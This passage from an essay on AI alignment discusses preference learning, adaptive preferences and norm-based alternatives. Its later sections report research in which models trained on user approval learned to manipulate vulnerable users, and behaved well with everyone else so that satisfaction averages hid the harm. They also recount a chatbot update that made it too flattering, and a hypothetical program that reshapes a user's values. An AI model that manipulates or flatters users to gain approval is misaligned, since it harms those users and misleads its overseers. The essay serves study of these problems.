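A company that counts only posts read will see the move from 50 to 75 percent as a success, although it leaves her worse off. At 90 percent she would do better to delete the app. If she does, her reading falls to zero and the company finally gets some evidence of what she wants on reflection. Collecting more clicks before then would not help, because the company would keep interpreting them the same way.

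The model also makes the normative assumption that only the reflective side's benefits count. This is plausible for someone who stays up until 3 a.m. reading posts she hates, but less plausible for the labourer's night out, which he may enjoy a great deal and regret only when a clerk asks him about his savings.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

Since a click, a survey answer and a request can all mislead, a designer may want to use them together. Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan show how in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). They treat everything a person does to guide a system as a choice from a set of alternatives. If someone pushes a robot's arm away from a vase, he has chosen that push over all the other pushes he could have made, including none. If he gives an instruction, he has chosen it over the other things he could have said. In its simplest form, their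 model is

P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where c is what he did, the sum runs over everything he could have done, and r is his reward function. The function ψ translates each signal into the behaviour it stands for, such as the path the robot's arm would take after the push. This is the Boltzmann model again, applied to signals as well as to ordinary choices.

The designer has to specify the set of alternatives and the translation for every kind of signal. Suppose a budgeting program plans to save the labourer's spare shilling, and he moves sixpence of it back to spending. If he could have moved any amount, he seems to think saving sixpence is about right. If the program let him move only sixpence or nothing, he might have wanted the whole shilling back. If he makes no correction, the program may infer that he approves of the plan, but he may not have noticed it or known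 he could change it.

Combining signals helps most when their errors have different causes. Suppose a person's comparison and his instruction each favour spending by odds of 4 to 1. If their errors are independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1. But if he gave both on payday evening, when he was hungry, the second may add almost nothing to the first. A designer who multiplies the odds anyway will be too confident. To find out how the errors are related, she needs a further assumption about how he produced the signals.

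Jeon and colleagues' approach makes these assumptions easier to see and dispute. It also lets a designer learn from which kind of signal someone chooses. For example, a man who switches a program off instead of correcting it may be telling the designer that small corrections would not be enough, or he may just have found the switch first.

### People who have learned to want little

All these methods assume that people who think about their choices will object to what is bad for them. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argue that deprived people often don't object, because they have adjusted their desires to what they can get. Philosophers call these adjusted desires adaptive preferences.

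Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5 percent of widowers but 2.5 percent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, and Sen took their answers as a sign that they had come to regard poor health as normal, not that they were healthier. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for most of her life. The kiln paid women less than men and never promoted them to more skilled work, but Jayamma did not complain, because she saw no prospect of anything else.

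Jayamma might have revised nothing under Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure, because her choices were consistent with her principles and both had formed in the same conditions. The same could be true of a labourer who says, after careful thought, that saving is not for people like him.

This argument is dangerous because it lets the observer decide, once again, whose preferences are mistaken. Greg could have said that Jamaicans who preferred leisure to goods had adapted to having few goods. The philosopher Serene Khader warns in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) against assuming that deprived women lack autonomy. Someone may accept a bad bargain knowing that it is bad, because they have no better one. Jayamma may have kept silent out of prudence, since she might have lost her job for complaining.

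Sen's example is the stronger of the two because doctors can examine widows and widowers without relying on what they say. No examination would show how much a labourer should value security in old age, but an observer can check whether the labourer has ever had a real alternative, and can sometimes provide one. Nussbaum proposes that governments secure a list of central capabilities, such as being able to be healthy, to learn and to take part in politics, and then leave people free not to use them. Under this proposal, an observer who judges Jayamma's preferences adaptive may add to her options but may not remove any. Jevons's winter gardens would be allowed, but his ban on factory work for mothers of young children would not, unless he could defend it as a protection for the children.

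Someone still has to choose which capabilities go on the list and pay to provide them. A government that can afford a clinic or a school, but not both, has to rank the capabilities they support. If it asks the people who would use the clinic or school, their answers may again reflect what they are used to.

### Systems that change what people want

An AI system that talks to someone every day could change the preferences it is supposed to follow, whereas a survey in Calcutta did not make widows content with poor health. Micah Carroll and colleagues analyse this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their framework, a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the system does, so the designer must decide which version the system should serve.

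Suppose the labourer values a good dinner at 2 and a raffle ticket at 1. A program can keep helping him buy dinners, or it can send him stories about raffle winners until he values a ticket at 5. He is better off with the dinners by his present preferences, but with the tickets by the preferences he would have after the stories. A program that learns to maximise his satisfaction, measured by his preferences at the time, can score higher by sending the stories.

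A designer could tell the program to serve only the user's original preferences. But if the program taught him to read and he came to love novels, this rule would give no weight to his new pleasure. The designer could require both his earlier and later selves to approve, but then the program could rarely help him change. Carroll and colleagues examine eight ways of defining the right objective and find that each either permits influence that seems bad or makes the system too cautious.

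Some evidence suggests that ordinary feeds can influence people. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Showing people more or fewer posts hostile to democracy and the other party changed their feelings towards that party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. This is a small effect over a short period, and it concerns attitudes to a party rather than people's wishes about their own lives.

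Training on users' approval can have worse effects. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate vulnerable users. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else. An average satisfaction score would hide this, and the people harmed would report being pleased. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often such training would produce this behaviour with real people.

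OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The users were judging the answers for themselves, and many presumably liked being flattered.

### Norms for a role instead of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that designers should stop treating preferences as the target, because preferences leave out much of what people value and people often construct them from their values as they go. They propose that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its social role, such as assistant, and that everyone with a stake in that role should be able to accept. People can agree on how an assistant ought to behave even if they want very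 different things from it.

Such norms might require the labourer's budgeting program to state both the interest rate and the final sum, take no commission from savings clubs, and change his plans only when he asks. It could lock his money away if he asked it to on a Monday, and check that he understood the terms. The program could do all of this without estimating his β or deciding whether he discounts the future too heavily. A norm against covert persuasion would also forbid the raffle stories, whatever he later thought of raffles.

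Defenders of the preference-based approach can reply that preferences still matter when people negotiate the norms. Whether a savings lock is a fair term depends partly on what people want from it, and people whose preferences are adaptive may agree to unfair terms. Norms also leave gaps. If the labourer asks the program whether he should save, a rule that it must serve his interests does not specify what those interests are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept this, because they still treat preferences as useful evidence while denying that satisfying them is the whole aim.

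Existing roles can also be unjust. Jevons's contemporaries had settled norms for how employers, magistrates and charitable visitors should treat poor people, and many of those norms were based on the belief that poor people could not manage money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require the agreement of the people affected, which rules out simply adopting the norms of the day. But a real negotiation takes time, and employers and savings banks can afford to send more people than labourers can.

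Two proposals from 2025 try to develop this approach. Sydney Levine and colleagues, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest that systems approximate the agreements people would reach, using rules of thumb where working out the full agreement would take too much effort. This makes the approach more practical, but the system then has to predict what labourers would accept, which requires a model of them. Joe Edelman and colleagues, in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want systems and institutions to represent people's values in more detail than a ranking of options can. A detailed record of why the labourer wants his night out would help a program tell a considered wish from a passing one, provided that he supplies the reasons himself and can correct them.
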